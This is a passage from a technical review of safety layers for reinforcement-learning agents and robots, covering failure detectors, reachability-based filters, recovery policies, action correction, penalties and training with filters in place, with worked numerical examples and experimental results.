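Bharadhwaj and colleagues' conservative critic reduced violations only slightly in these tests. Bethell and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, with at most one failure signal per episode. When they replaced the obstacles with hazard zones that imposed a cost at every step, ADVICE did about as well as the methods that learn from costs. Its advantage therefore seems to come from making better use of rare failures.

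A layer trained with obstacles in random positions also cut violations by more than half over 1,000 episodes when used with a fixed wall of obstacles. Both environments reward the agent for driving to a goal, so this is evidence that the layer can work in a new layout, but it doesn't test whether the layer works on a new task.

### Predicting when failure will come

A detector can be too cautious because of what the agent learned early in training. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) connects this to primacy bias, the tendency of an agent's first experiences to influence it for a long time. An untrained agent fails often, and if each failure brings a large penalty, it may conclude that almost everything is dangerous and stop exploring, so it never collects the evidence that would correct this belief.

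They demonstrate the problem on a small grid that represents an island. The agent sees an image of the whole grid and has to reach a goal without entering the water. A standard agent learned to give nearly every action a low value, and it moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out. The researchers then gave another agent one extra input, its distance from the nearest water. This agent learned to give low values to cells beside the water and high values to cells further away, and it reached the goal.

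The extra input helps because the network can associate the penalties with being close to water. Without it, the network must learn from images which cells are dangerous, and it generalises a few bad experiences to the whole island. Resetting the network during training, a known remedy for primacy bias, caused many more failures here without improving performance much.

Most environments don't supply a distance to danger, so Mani and colleagues train a steps-to-cost model to estimate it. After each episode, the algorithm labels every state with the number of actions that followed before the agent reached an unsafe state. If the agent never reached one, the label is a fixed horizon H, such as 40 or 80 steps. The model takes a state and produces a probability for each possible label. Its loss is

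−log P(δ | s),

where δ is the recorded label. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what actually happened.

Suppose the records contain 100 visits to (7, 2) on the track. In 20 the car accelerated and crashed after one step, in 10 it held its speed and crashed after two steps, and in the other 70 it braked and stayed safe. A well-trained model assigns a probability of 0.2 to one step, 0.1 to two steps and 0.7 to H.

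SQRL can give the same score to a certain crash ten steps ahead and a small chance of an immediate crash. The steps-to-cost model distinguishes the two because it assigns a probability of 1 to ten steps in the first case and a small probability to one step in the second. In practice, the model groups steps into bins of four, which makes short times slightly less precise.

The task policy receives these probabilities as inputs alongside the original state and learns from the reward and the cost how to use them. The model is not strictly a safety layer, because nothing stops the policy from taking a dangerous action. The advantage of this freedom is that an inaccurate early estimate can't prevent the exploration that would correct it, but it also makes the model unsuitable as the only protection where a single failure is unacceptable.

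### Whether the extra input helps

Mani and colleagues added the model to four safe reinforcement learning algorithms and tested each on four simulated tasks. In all 16 combinations, average performance rose and the average cost or number of failures fell.

The size of the improvement varied. With constrained policy optimisation, a standard algorithm for problems with a cost budget, a simulated hand dropped a pen 4,797 times during training instead of 6,667. A simulated car completed its route 47% of the time instead of 9%, although the five runs differed widely. In the two navigation tasks, costs fell by only 2% to 7%, and most of the benefit was higher reward.

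The model can also work alongside a layer that rejects actions. On the navigation tasks, one such layer, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic, kept costs low but made the agent overcautious. Adding the steps-to-cost inputs helped that agent learn its task faster.

To test transfer, the researchers trained the model while a simulated robot learned to press buttons in the right order, and then used it while the robot learned to drive to a goal. They had to merge the robot's separate sensor readings for buttons, hazards and goals so that both tasks had the same inputs. They compared several versions:

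| Steps-to-cost model on the new task | Result when the task policy starts from scratch |
|---|---|
| None | slowest learning |
| Trained on the old task, then frozen | faster learning and earlier compliance with the cost limit, but lower final performance than a new model |
| Trained on the old task, then updated | final performance similar to a new model, with earlier compliance |

When the task policy also came from the old task, the frozen model still sped up learning, and updating it helped further. The frozen model also helped when the researchers changed the cost limit, as expected, since its labels don't depend on that limit.

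Mani and colleagues attribute the frozen model's lower final performance to differences in where costs occur between the two tasks. For example, pressing the wrong button incurs a cost in the old task, but the new task has no buttons. The results are encouraging evidence that some knowledge of danger carries over, though they come from one pair of tasks with the same robot.

The model's predictions may also depend on how the agent used to behave. For example, if every recorded driver accelerated at (7, 2), the model would predict that a crash at the next step was certain, although a driver who braked would be safe. The model is trained on data from many past policies, which in one comparison worked better than using data from only the current policy. The oldest records are discarded to keep its estimates relevant to the current policy.

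Mani and colleagues acknowledge another weakness: a state that leads unavoidably to failure looks safe if the failure is many steps away.

### Judging danger from camera images

Some failures are easy to see but hard to define in terms of positions and speeds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that must not spill sweets from an open bag. The robot can't see where each sweet is, and it is hard to write equations for how the bag and its contents move. If the robot pulls up the closed end too sharply, the sweets will fall out even if it stops at once, so it has to anticipate spills as well as recognize them.

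The safety layer works inside a world model, a network trained to predict what the robot will observe. An encoder turns camera images and joint positions into a latent state, z. A second network predicts the next latent state, z′, from z and an action. Neither part requires safety labels.

A person or program then labels recorded images as safe or failed. A small classifier ℓ(z) learns from them by minimising the average of

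max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) over safe images, plus the average of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) over failed ones.

Here δ is a small positive number. The loss is zero once every safe image scores at least δ and every failed one at most −δ. The classifier thus replaces the hand-written distance to failure that reachability methods usually need.

The classifier recognises only spills that have already happened. To find states from which a spill is unavoidable, Nakamura and colleagues apply Fisac and colleagues' discounted reachability equation to latent states. They use the classifier's score ℓ(z) as the current safety margin and the world model to predict what follows each action. Reinforcement learning approximates the resulting value, V(z), and trains a fallback policy at the same time, using only transitions generated by the world model. In one experiment, each simulated run starts from a recorded image and lasts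 25 steps, to keep it close to the real data. When the robot is running, the safety layer predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If that state's value is at or below a threshold, the fallback policy acts instead.

A learned classifier changes how the discount affects these values. Suppose it gives exactly +1 to every safe image and −1 to every failed one. A state from which the agent can always avoid failure then has a value of 1. A doomed state that can put off failure for at most n steps has a value of

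1 − 2γⁿ.

With γ = 0.9, this is negative only if n is 6 or less, so a threshold of zero would accept states where failure is unavoidable but more than 6 steps away. A threshold of 0.4 extends the range to 11 steps without rejecting any safe state. On the track, where the margin was a distance, raising the threshold did not help. A real classifier's scores are less regular, and the world model introduces further errors, but the longer range is still a good reason to use a positive threshold. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.4, which they say allows for numerical errors and delays.

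### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

The first experiment used a simple simulated vehicle avoiding an obstacle, a problem that exact methods can solve. The layer received only images and the vehicle's heading. It misclassified 1.4% of the doomed states as safe and 2.7% of the safe ones as doomed. For a layer with access to the exact position and dynamics, these error rates were 5% and 1%. From 250 starting points where an exact controller could avoid the obstacle, the image-based fallback policy succeeded in 240 and the one with exact information succeeded in 246. Working from images reduced performance only slightly, at least in an environment this simple.

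When the world model was trained on data from a vehicle that had never turned right, the layer classified states as doomed if a right turn was the only escape. This gap in the data made the layer overcautious, but a gap can also make it miss dangers. A world model trained on data without spills can't predict them, so the method needs some unsafe data.

In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them, though it could touch and tilt them. In one failed run, the classifier flagged a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, while the value function had flagged the state as doomed at step 14, when they started to tip. The researchers also trained an SQRL critic with the same world model and classifier and compared the two methods over 50 starting positions.

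| Layer | Block lifted safely | Other blocks toppled | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent-space layer | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Both layers used the same features, so the comparison isolates the effect of what each layer calculates from them. SQRL's critic was very sensitive to its threshold. The reachability layer avoided the trade-off involved in choosing that threshold, but it still allowed 10 failures in 50 runs, only four fewer than the better SQRL setting.

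The third experiment used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 of random movements, 150 in which a person picked up the bag without spilling, and 150 with spills. They labelled the failures by hand. When a person operated the arm remotely, the layer prevented sharp pulls on the closed end and slowed sideways movements. It didn't intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

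The researchers then used the same layer with two policies that imitate human demonstrations. The first had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the layer and in 4 with it, and three of those 4 spills were a single Skittle. The second policy had learned a safe grip. It spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the layer, so the layer did not interfere with it. This is good evidence that the layer works with different policies, although both had the task of picking up the same bag.

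Bags of other colours and a black tablecloth made no difference. With two kinds of M&M's, however, the layer failed to prevent a spill when the researchers replayed a recorded unsafe movement. It intervened for one of them, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the bags as similar, but that the world model, which had been trained only on Skittles, could not predict how a stiffer bag would move. The layer needs such predictions to judge whether an action is safe.

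The layer also hands control to the fallback policy only at the last moment. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, 2025) argues that this abrupt switching can disrupt the task, and that value functions learned in the usual way are unsuitable for gentler corrections, partly because of the classifier, whose sign marks failure. With a method designed for smooth corrections, the robot completed its task twice as often as with switching.

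### What each representation can express

ADVICE measures how similar a situation is to past failures. It requires no assumption about what the agent will do next and works with few examples of failure, but it gives early warning only if the situations before a failure resemble the failure itself. The steps-to-cost model measures how soon danger will occur. A task policy can use its output to distinguish a distant danger from an immediate one, or a small risk from a near certainty. The latent-space layer measures how avoidable a failure is, which is the information needed to decide whether to reject an action.

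The track shows how these can disagree. Suppose the records come mostly from a driver who accelerates whenever possible.

| Situation | ADVICE | Steps-to-cost model | Latent-space layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding speed at (5, 3), which is fatal | discards the record, so the decision depends on its neighbours | does not judge actions | rejects, because no action can save the car at (8, 3) |
| The state (7, 2), from which braking is safe | judges each action separately | predicts a crash at the next step | recognises the state as safe |
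| The state (8, 3), which is doomed | labels whatever the car does there unsafe | predicts a crash at the next step | recognises the state as doomed |

The last column assumes an accurate classifier, value function and world model. The data must include enough braking for the world model to predict its effect. Avoidability is the hardest of these quantities to learn. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal guarantee.

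All three also depend on what the features retain. As *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out, a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same latent state, and the layer then has to treat them alike. One of the two decisions must be wrong. The paper compares three places where safety labels can enter:

- A classifier learns from the labels after the world model has finished training. The real robot arm used this design.
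- The labels are part of the world model's own training, so that it has a reason to retain details relevant to safety. The simulated experiments with the vehicle and the blocks worked this way.
- A separate encoder learns from the labels alone and runs beside an unchanged world model.

Using labels earlier should help the features separate the labelled failures, but may tie the features more closely to those failures. If the robot arm's owner later decides that it must not crush the bag either, a world model trained without labels can stay unchanged if it retains signs of crushing. The designer still has to train a new classifier and recompute the value function, since V depends on the definition of failure.

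## Blocking, replacing, adjusting or penalising unsafe actions

A detector only produces a score, so the layer also needs a rule for what to do when the score is too high. Masking removes the unsafe actions and lets the task policy choose among the rest. Replacement hands control to a fallback policy. Adjustment changes the proposed action just enough to bring its score down to an acceptable level. A penalty makes risky actions less rewarding, so the task policy learns to propose them less often, but it does not block them.

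### Masking

Suppose a task policy chooses among four actions, and a critic has estimated the risk of each.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Original probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Probability with threshold 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability with threshold 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

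Masking sets the probability of every action above the threshold to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. With a threshold of 0.1, masking removes only action 1. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.5, so each one doubles. With a threshold of 0.05, masking also removes action 2, and the last two probabilities grow fivefold.

The first threshold lowers the average risk from 0.18 to 0.055 and the average reward from 0.77 to 0.54. The second lowers the risk to 0.018, but the reward falls to 0.15 because the action that best balances risk and reward is now masked. A small change in the threshold can therefore greatly reduce the reward if it leaves a useful action just above the threshold.

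SQRL uses the same rule to define its constrained policy. A layer can't apply this rule directly to continuous actions such as steering angles, because it can't list them all. Srinivasan and colleagues instead sample actions from the task policy, discard those with risk above the threshold and choose among the rest, favouring those the task policy made more likely. If none passes, the agent takes the least risky one, as with the conservative critic. In their experiments, these last-resort actions usually steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

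Sampling works only if the task policy proposes acceptable actions often enough. If a share q of its probability is on such actions, the chance that all k samples fail is

(1 − q)ᵏ.

If each action sampled from the task policy has a 5% chance of being safe, the chance that 100 independent samples contain no safe action is 0.6%, but this rises to 37% if each has only a 1% chance. Masking is therefore least reliable when the policy is almost certain to choose something dangerous. It also needs the policy's action probabilities, or at least many samples. If a policy produces only one action in each state, masking that action leaves no alternative.

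### Handing control to a fallback policy

Replacement works even if the task policy has no good alternative to offer. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use a safety critic of the same kind as SQRL's, with a different rule:

execute the task policy's action if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and the recovery policy's action otherwise.

The recovery policy is a fallback that tries to bring the agent back to a nearby state where the task policy can continue. Some earlier methods required the agent to be able to return to its starting position, which is often impractical.

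Training begins offline. Before the agent attempts its task, the researchers collect records of deliberate failures, which are used to train both the critic and the recovery policy. In the navigation tasks, a simple program places the agent at random and steers it into the nearest obstacle. In the robot gripper tasks, another program moves the gripper towards a block and adds random movements once it is close, so that it is likely to knock something over. Each dataset has between 6,000 and 20,000 transitions, of which 2% to 17% contain a violation. The records don't need to show the task being completed, so they could also come from other tasks in the same environment.

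Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free version is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest score from the critic. The model-based version learns to predict the next state and then plans a short sequence of actions that minimises

Q(ŝ₀, a₀) + Q(ŝ₁, a₁) + … + Q(ŝ_H, a_H),

where ŝ₀ is the current state and the later ŝ are predictions. Depending on the task, H was between 5 and 15 steps.

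The agent then learns its task while the critic and the recovery policy continue to learn. Overrides can keep the task policy from learning about the actions it proposes. Suppose the car is at (5, 3) and the task policy proposes holding its speed, but the recovery policy brakes and the car moves to (7, 2). If the transition is recorded with braking as the action, the task policy learns nothing about its own proposal and may keep repeating it.

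The solution is to relabel the action in the task policy's copy of the record, so that holding speed is listed as the action that led to (7, 2). This is correct for the car with its layer, though not for the car alone. The critic and the recovery policy still learn from the true record. When researchers tested this change on a block-lifting task, the agent rarely completed the task without relabelling. The relabelled records can become outdated, because the result of a proposed action changes as the critic and the recovery policy learn.

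### How Recovery RL performed

The Recovery RL paper used six simulated tasks. Four involved navigation, one of them from images alone. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block from among others without toppling any, and in the harder version it also had to avoid a moving arm. The paper compared Recovery RL with an agent that ignored safety and with five methods that include safety in the task policy's objective, among them SQRL. All the methods with a safety critic had the same offline data.

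The main measure was

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1),

counted over the whole of training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. This measure is very sensitive when violations are rare. An agent with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, and a single violation halves its score.

The separate counts also support Recovery RL, though less strongly. It was among the safest methods on every task, and it succeeded at least as often as the next best method on all but the moving-arm task. The model-free recovery policy did much worse than the model-based one on the block-lifting tasks, perhaps because the model-based policy plans several steps ahead, which compensates for errors in the critic.

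The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. Guided by an overhead camera, the robot had to move the tip of its arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. Recovery RL did about three times as well as the next best method on the same ratio, but this comparison included only two other methods, with only three runs of each.

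In most simulated tasks, the recovery policy was usually already in control when a violation occurred. It was in control for at least 95% of violations in the block-lifting task without the moving arm, and for at least 83% in the maze where the agent knew its position. On the physical robot, it was not in control for any violation, so the critic had missed all of them.

Thananjeyan and colleagues find the simulated result encouraging because a layer that detects danger could call a human instead of relying on a weak recovery policy. But they count a violation against the recovery policy even when the critic detected the danger too late. A human can't prevent those failures either, and the percentages don't show how many there were.

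Removing the offline phase sharply reduced performance on the block-lifting task, while stopping the critic and recovery policy from learning after that phase reduced it much less. The method still performed well on this task with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000.

### Moving to the nearest acceptable action

Replacing a proposed action discards all of it, even when a small change would make it safe. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) compute the smallest change that keeps a physical quantity, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, within a safety limit.

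Let c(s) be the present value of such a quantity and C its upper limit. A network learns from past transitions how sensitive the quantity is to each component of the action. It outputs these sensitivities as a vector g(s), which gives a prediction for the next step:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a.

The prediction is linear in the action, although the sensitivities can vary with the state in complicated ways. If μ is the task policy's proposal, the layer must find the action a that

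minimises ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c(s) + g · a ≤ C.

If the proposal already meets the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest acceptable action lies exactly on the limit. To find it, add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ:

L = ½‖a − μ‖² + λ( c(s) + g · a − C ).

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = μ − λg, so the correction goes straight against the direction that raises c fastest. Substituting this into c(s) + g · a = C gives the size of the correction, and both cases combine into

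λ = max{ 0, (c(s) + g · μ − C) / (g · g) }, a = μ − λg.

Suppose a room is at 24 degrees, its limit is 25, and a controller proposes the action (2, 1). If the sensitivities are (1, 0.5), the predicted temperature is 26.5. The formula gives λ = 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, so the layer changes the action to (0.8, 0.4). The predicted temperature is then exactly 25.

This takes a few lines of code and almost no computing time. When there are several limits, Dalal and colleagues assume that at most one constrains the solution at a time, so they calculate λ for each limit and correct only for the one with the largest λ.

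Choosing the largest λ can give the wrong action when the constrained quantities have different scales. Suppose the proposed action is 2 and the limits are a ≤ 1 and 10a ≤ 5. The multipliers are 1 and 0.15, so the layer corrects for the first limit and outputs 1, which still breaks the second. The correct output is 0.5, where only the second limit is active, so the formula fails even though its assumption holds. The experiments probably avoided this problem because all their limits were on distances to walls.

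Dalal and colleagues trained the sensitivities on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Choosing a new random action at every step produced a better layer than repeating one action for a whole episode because the data was more varied, even though repeating actions gave more accurate predictions on the validation data.

The layer was tested on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set the velocity of a ball in a bounded space, and in the other two it controlled the thrust of a spaceship moving between walls. The agent with the layer had no violations in ten runs of each task. It also learned faster, and on the spaceship tasks it was the only agent that learned at all.

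### Why looking one step ahead fails for the car

For the car on the track, let the action be the new speed v′. The next position is exactly x + v′, so the linear model has no error. The constraint is x + v′ ≤ 9. At (5, 3), holding speed gives a predicted position of 8, so the layer accepts the action, even though (8, 3) is doomed.

A more accurate network wouldn't help, because the model already predicts position perfectly, and position alone doesn't show whether the car can stop.

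Dalal and colleagues restrict their method to systems where actions have short-term consequences, and they leave some slack for inertia. In their spaceship tasks, corrections began 0.05 from the walls of a corridor 1 wide. On the track, lowering the limit from 9 to 6 prevents every crash, provided the car brakes as hard as it can whenever no speed meets the limit. But a car standing at cell 6 could then never move forward, even though it could safely drive slowly to cell 9, because the slack has to cover the braking distance from top speed and applies at every speed.

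### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A one-step check is sufficient if the quantity it checks already accounts for the future. The value V from reachability analysis does this, because it includes the braking distance. A barrier function is a margin of this kind combined with a limit on how much of it the agent may use up in one step. With a learned critic Q for which high scores mean safety, the condition is

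Q(s, a) ≥ β Q(s, a_safe),

where a_safe is the fallback policy's action and β is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The layer looks for the action closest to the proposal that meets this condition.

Suppose a cart is 8 metres from a wall, can stop instantly and proposes to move 3 metres at every step. Its margin is its distance from the wall. With β = 0.5, it may cover at most half of the remaining distance per step, so its distances from the wall are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. With β = 0, it may cover all of the remaining distance, so they are 5, 2 and 0. The higher β makes the cart slow down as it approaches the wall.

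This smoothness comes with false alarms. At (3, 3) on the track, holding speed leads to a margin of 0 and braking leads to a margin of 3. Both actions are safe, but any β above zero forces the car to brake.

A learned critic is usually not linear in the action, so the formula used by Dalal and colleagues no longer applies. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) search for an acceptable action with a fixed number of gradient steps and use the fallback policy if they find none. They train the critic against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. Other designs try actions along the line between the proposed action and the fallback action. Both kinds of search add computation at every time step.

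A barrier also needs a score that falls gradually as danger approaches, so values based on a classifier's safe-or-failed labels work poorly.

### Learning the correction itself

A residual layer learns what to add to the proposed action. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a robot hand with 16 joints by adapting ResSafe, a method for humanoid robots. The hand has to turn and move an object into one target pose after another without dropping it.

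The researchers first train the task policy and then freeze it. A second network sees its proposed action and outputs a correction δ. The hand executes

a = clip( a_task + δ, −1, 1 ),

where clipping keeps each component within its permitted range. Reinforcement learning trains the correction with a reward at every step of

r = 1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/16).

An episode ends without further reward if the object gets more than 0.3 metres from the hand. The network therefore gets the most reward by keeping the object in the hand for a long time with small corrections. With w = 0.5, correcting every joint by 0.1 lowers the step's reward from 1 to 0.995, and correcting every joint by 1 lowers it to 0.67. Even a large correction increases the total reward if it prevents a drop that would end the episode many steps early.

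The original ResSafe reward subtracts the squared correction from 1, so it can become negative. A network could then get a higher total reward by failing quickly than by continuing. The new formula always gives a positive reward.

The weight w is also an input to the network, and during training it takes random values between 0 and 2. An operator can therefore change how strongly the layer intervenes without retraining it. Lower values allow larger corrections.

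Chuang and colleagues compared their layer with a switching layer and a barrier layer, using a simulated rubber duck and about 51,000 goals for each setting.

| Layer | Goals reached | Goals with a drop | Average time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s |
| Residual, w = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s |
| Barrier, β = 0.9 | 87.4% | 6.6% | 185 s |
| Barrier, β = 0.95 | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s |
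| Switching | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s |

The switching layer prevented few drops and reduced the share of goals reached the most. The stricter barrier layer prevented almost as many drops as the residual layer, but its share of goals reached was 9 percentage points lower. Chuang and colleagues observe that an object in a seemingly stable grip can slip after a barely visible finger movement. A layer that slightly corrects every action may handle such slips better than one that must first predict which action is unsafe.

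The residual layer's lead may depend partly on selection, because the researchers trained three versions for each object and used the one that reached the most goals. In a separate test of the reward formula, also with the duck and w = 0.5, three versions averaged 80.4%, compared with 91.3% in the table. Results therefore seem to vary considerably between training runs.

The tests on the real hand used the residual layer with four objects and did not repeat the comparison with the other layers. When motion-capture cameras supplied the object's position, the residual layer cut drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, but the share of goals reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46 and the share of goals reached fell from 71.8% to 66.7%.

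The layer did worse in situations unlike its training. The hand picked up a rubber duck and set it upright in 7 of 10 attempts without the layer and in 3 of 10 with it. The layer is also specific to one object and one task policy. Its reward doesn't include the task, but it learns to correct a particular policy's actions. Training a new layer takes about four hours, compared with 28 hours or more for a new task policy.

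### Subtracting risk from the reward

The simplest penalty is a fixed loss of reward for failure. If there is a safety critic, the penalty can depend on predicted risk, so it also applies to risky actions that happen to turn out well. The task policy then favours actions with a high value of

r(s, a) − w Q(s, a).

With w = 0.5, the four actions in the first table have values of 0.85, 0.76, 0.19 and −0.005, so action 1, the riskiest, is still the best. With w = 1, the values are 0.70, 0.72, 0.18 and −0.01, and action 2 has the highest value. Action 2 becomes the best at a weight of about 0.91 and remains so until the weight reaches 10, above which action 3 becomes the best.

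The right weight depends on the task's reward, which is a serious drawback for a task-agnostic layer. If all four rewards were ten times as large, a weight of 1 would again select the riskiest action, but a threshold of 0.1 would still reject it. When Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned a fixed penalty for failure on their six simulated tasks, the best values ranged from 20 to 3,000. They still found this simple method surprisingly effective.

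Dalal and colleagues had less success with penalties for coming too close to a wall. They tried starting the penalty at six different distances. At every distance, a substantial share of episodes ended in a violation, and the best distance differed between tasks. In the spaceship tasks, the penalty gave worse results than no penalty.

An adaptive weight avoids some of this tuning. SQRL adds the term ν(ε − Q(s, a)) to the task policy's objective and adjusts ν during training. In simplified form, the update is

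ν ← max{ 0, ν + η( average risk − ε ) },

where η is the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while the policy's actions are too risky on average and falls when they are safer than necessary.

Suppose ε is 0.1, η is 1, ν starts at 0.5, and the policy always switches immediately to the best of the four actions. It first chooses action 1, with a risk of 0.30, so ν rises by 0.2 at each update until it reaches 1.1. The policy then chooses action 2, with a risk of 0.08, and ν falls by 0.02 per update. After ten of these updates, ν is 0.9, and the policy returns to action 1 for one update before the cycle repeats. The average risk over the cycle is exactly 0.1, but one choice in eleven has three times the permitted risk.

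Real policies change more gradually, but the penalty weight, like a cost budget, controls only an average. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore combine it with masking. The mask blocks individual actions, while the weighted penalty trains the underlying policy to propose acceptable ones. Other penalties depend on how far the task policy departs from an agent already known to be safe.

### Comparing the responses

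Suppose the actions are four settings of a dial, so action 2 is the nearest to action 1. The task policy proposes action 1, the threshold is 0.1, and the fallback policy always takes the least risky action.

| Response | Action executed | Expected reward | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.055 |
| Replacement | 4 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Adjustment | 2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
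| Penalty, weight 1 | 1 at first, 2 after learning | 1, then 0.8 | 0.30, then 0.08 |

Replacement is the most abrupt response and loses the most reward here, but it also leaves the largest margin for error in the critic's estimates. If the critic has underestimated every risk by 0.03, adjustment executes an action with a true risk of 0.11, which is above the threshold, while the fallback action's true risk is only 0.04. An adjusted action often lies at the threshold, so even a small underestimate can mean that its true risk is above it.

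Replacement is also the easiest method to support with a guarantee, because a designer with an accurate model can check in advance that the fallback policy will succeed. Masking is only as reliable as the critic's scores and the task policy's alternatives. The closed-form adjustment guarantees the smallest change that satisfies the model, but the car example shows that the adjusted action can still be unsafe. A residual layer doesn't check its output against any limit, and a penalty can't rule out any action.

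The task policy also learns differently from each response. After masking, the executed action is one the task policy could have chosen, so the policy can learn from the record as usual. After replacement, the records must be relabelled to connect the policy's proposal with the outcome. Even then, an override can hide how bad a proposal was. In the temperature example, the layer turns both (2, 1) and (4, 2) into (0.8, 0.4), so the task policy gets no signal to prefer the milder proposal. A penalty based on risk would distinguish between them. Without such a signal, the task policy may keep proposing actions that the layer rejects, and the two can deadlock.

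Wu and colleagues compared policies trained with the barrier layer to policies that had it added only after training. In their simulated game, two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a field, and a robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Without the layer, policies trained with a fixed penalty avoided violations in 75.9% of games, and those trained with an adaptive penalty in 69.1%. Adding the layer after training raised these figures to 89.2% and 91.5%, but the policies won only 53.5% and 44.6% of their games. Policies trained with the layer from the start were about as safe, at 90.0%, and won 76.5%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference in wins to the layer having to repeatedly correct unsafe actions from the policies trained without it.

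## Training the task policy with the layer in place

A designer can add a safety layer to a trained task policy or train the policy with the layer in place from the start. Adding it afterwards is convenient because the same layer could protect any existing policy. But the layer changes the effects of the actions the policy proposes, and a policy trained without the layer may respond badly to those changes.

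### A policy that insists on a blocked route

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. One takes 4 steps and crosses a bridge that collapses once in every hundred crossings, and the other takes 10 steps and avoids the bridge. The reward is −1 per step, with no penalty for a collapse, so a task policy trained without a safety layer always takes the bridge.

A perfect layer replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone. With this layer added, the robot takes one step to the edge of the bridge and proposes to cross. The layer rejects this, and its fallback policy moves the robot back to the fork. The task policy chooses its action from the current state alone, so it sends the robot towards the bridge again. The robot goes back and forth for ever, although the long route is safe. If the fallback policy kept the robot still instead, the robot would stay at the edge for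 ever.

A policy with some randomness eventually escapes. If it chooses the long route 1% of the time, it makes an average of 99 failed trips first, which wastes 198 steps.

Adding a layer late can also be harmless. On the track, the policy that rushes to cell 9 crashes without a layer, but with one it gets there in five steps, as fast as any safe policy. Here the override still leaves the car closer to its goal, so the policy can continue from there. Rahman and colleagues also searched for deadlocks in AdvEx-RL and found none.

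*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes a milder form of the same conflict in robots, called chattering. The controller keeps choosing actions that would violate a constraint and the layer keeps blocking them, so the robot moves jerkily and inefficiently.

Training with the layer in place solves the problem at the bridge. With a discount of 0.9, going straight to the long route has a value of −6.5. Trying the bridge once first lowers this to −7.2, and trying it forever lowers it to −10. A policy that explores both routes will therefore learn to go round. It can learn this from the time lost in failed attempts, without any signal that the bridge is dangerous.

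### The filtered environment

Oh and colleagues prove that this works in general. They treat the layer as part of the world in which the task policy learns. If φ(s, a) is the action that the layer executes when the policy proposes a, the policy experiences these transition probabilities and rewards:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)),

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

The states of this filtered environment are those in the safe set Ω, and the task policy may still propose any action. At (5, 3) on the track, for example, the car brakes and moves to (7, 2) whether the policy proposes holding speed or braking.

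The filtered environment is itself a Markov decision process, because the next state depends only on the current state and the proposal. The theorem makes three claims about it:

1. Whatever the task policy proposes during training, the agent never leaves the safe set.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
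3. If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible there, then the same policy, running with the same layer, is within ε of the best return that any policy can achieve without ever risking failure.

The safety claim holds because, by definition, a perfect layer ensures that every executed action keeps the agent in the safe set, so an agent that starts there stays there. The convergence claim holds because a proof for every Markov decision process of this kind also applies to the filtered one. Convergence still requires the algorithm's usual conditions, such as enough exploration.

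The claim about returns needs a short argument. In the filtered environment, the best achievable value satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[ V(s′) ] }.

For an agent that may choose only safe actions, the equation is

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ] }.

These two maxima are equal. A perfect layer never executes an unsafe action and executes any safe action the policy proposes, so the proposals lead to exactly the set of safe actions. At (4, 2), for example, the car can propose a new speed of 1, 2 or 3. If the layer changes 3 to 2, the best of the three proposals is still the better of speeds 1 and 2. Because of the discount, each equation has only one solution, so the best values are the same. A policy's return in the filtered environment is the return from the actions the agent executes, so a nearly optimal policy there is also nearly optimal among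 safe policies.

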